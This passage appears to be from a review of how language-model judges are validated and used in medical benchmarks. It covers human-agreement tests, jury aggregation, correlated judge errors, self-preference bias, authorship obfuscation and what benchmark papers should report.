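*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to datasets, such as NOHARM's, in which different people label different items. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) to rise by a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 among the humans can fall to 0.56 with the model included.

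With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and about 100 items were often enough for the test. On the one dataset with independent correct labels, eight of the nine model set-ups at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that guesses at random can pass when people hardly agree. They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that humans and the model share.

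### When a jury helps

A jury can cancel a bias that its members do not share. If one of three judges adds six points to the scores of its own model family, averaging reduces the advantage to two points. If every developer with a tested model also has one equally biased judge on the jury, all the models gain two points and their order stays the same. But a developer without a judge on the jury has a two-point disadvantage.

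Taking the median limits the effect of an extreme judge. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used the median score of five models to rate medical answers for seven kinds of harm. Gemma 3 27B scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, which would have distorted a mean more than it did the median. However, Ministral 14B wrote all the answers and was also on the jury, where its score was among those that were most often the median. Even a moderate bias in its own favour could therefore have affected the results.

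Shared errors survive both the average and the median. The loss depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. By a standard formula, the number of independent judges that a jury is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones and 100 judges are worth fewer than five.

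Measured values are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones on questions about which of two answers people would prefer, so even a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different prompts did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only two to two and a half independent ones on a test of everyday reasoning. The jury did no better than its best member, and the paper argues that no weighting of the votes could have fixed this. These tests were not medical, but the best jury in MedQADE was also barely better than its best judge.

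The judges in a jury can also rank models in the same order but disagree on how good they are. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues defined a score of 8 out of 10 as work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two of the nine models reached it. A medical benchmark that used a score threshold to label models "safe" would have the same problem, and its developers would need clinician labels to set the threshold.

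Juries of models from several developers therefore help counter self-preference, but benchmark builders should not treat the models' votes as independent opinions. The money for a fourth or fifth judge may be better spent on physician labels.

### Hiding authorship and excluding related judges

Hiding the authors' names did not prevent self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' experiment. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text itself. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but self-preference returned when they removed more of the differences in style between two answers. They suggest that judges can recognise and favour their own work at several levels of meaning. Rewriting a medical answer while preserving its content would leave the choice of tests and drugs unchanged.

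Rewriting can also change the medical meaning. About 11% of GPT-4o-mini's rewordings of medical questions failed an entailment check. If a model rewrites the answers in a neutral style, that style may be more familiar to judges from the same model family. Rewriting is probably best used as a test of the judge. If scores change a lot when only the style changes, the judge is unreliable.

Asking a judge to reason before it votes does not solve the problem either. When Roytburg and colleagues tried this on mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B still supported their own wrong answers about 18 points more than other models' wrong answers.

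Excluding the tested model's family from the jury removes family preference more directly, but it can make scores impossible to compare fairly. Suppose judges from developers A, B and C would give the same set of answers 70, 75 and 80 points. If no judge scores its own developer's model, A's model gets an average of 77.5 and C's gets 72.5, even if their answers are equally good. Benchmark builders can avoid this by first measuring each judge's strictness on answers from models unrelated to any of the judges, then adjusting the scores for it. They could also use one fixed jury from developers whose models they do not test, although that may exclude the best judges.

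Some benchmarks still let models judge their own responses. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to score how models respond to child-safety risks, and GPT-5.4 was also among the models tested. The researchers tuned the jury to match labels from parents and clinicians, which should limit its biases, though not necessarily equally for every model.

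Using human labels to check whether a judge favors related models costs less than using a larger jury. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same developer as one of the four tested models. Compared with human labels, it underrated that model by 4.1 points and the others by 3.9, so there was no sign that it favored the related model. However, the judge was matching product titles to a catalogue, which leaves less room for preference than judging medical advice.

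### What a benchmark paper should report

For every operation, a benchmark paper should give the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full prompt. A name such as "GPT-5" is not enough because developers update models under the same name. None of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed had tested whether a judge's scores were stable over time. Lopez and colleagues set a good example by publishing the dated version of GPT-5.1, its temperature (a setting that controls randomness), its maximum reply length and all the prompts, along with the results of the clinician's checks.

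The counts and clinician checks depend on the operation:

| Operation | Counts to report | Error estimate from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Items written by each model, and how many reached the key | Share of appropriate options that no model proposed |
| Filtering | Items before and after, with reasons for removal | Share of sound items among those discarded, and of unsuitable items among those kept |
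| Merging | Options before and after, and the size of each group | Share of merged options with a false merge, and duplicates left per case |
| Extracting and summarising | Records processed, and facts or statements produced | Share of facts that are wrong, missing or lack a necessary condition |
| Matching | Pairs accepted and rejected | Share of accepted pairs that do not match, and of rejected pairs that do |
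| Judging | Answers scored, and judges used for each tested model | Sensitivity and specificity for each tested model |

Each error estimate needs a confidence interval, the number of clinicians, and a description of how the builders chose the cases and what the clinicians could see. Researchers should also state whether they corrected the scores and, if so, how.

Benchmark builders should publish the discarded items, the original wordings behind each merged option and the models' saved answers, unless patient privacy prevents it. Other researchers could then separate options that were wrongly merged, restore a missing treatment and rescore the saved answers without paying to run the whole benchmark again.
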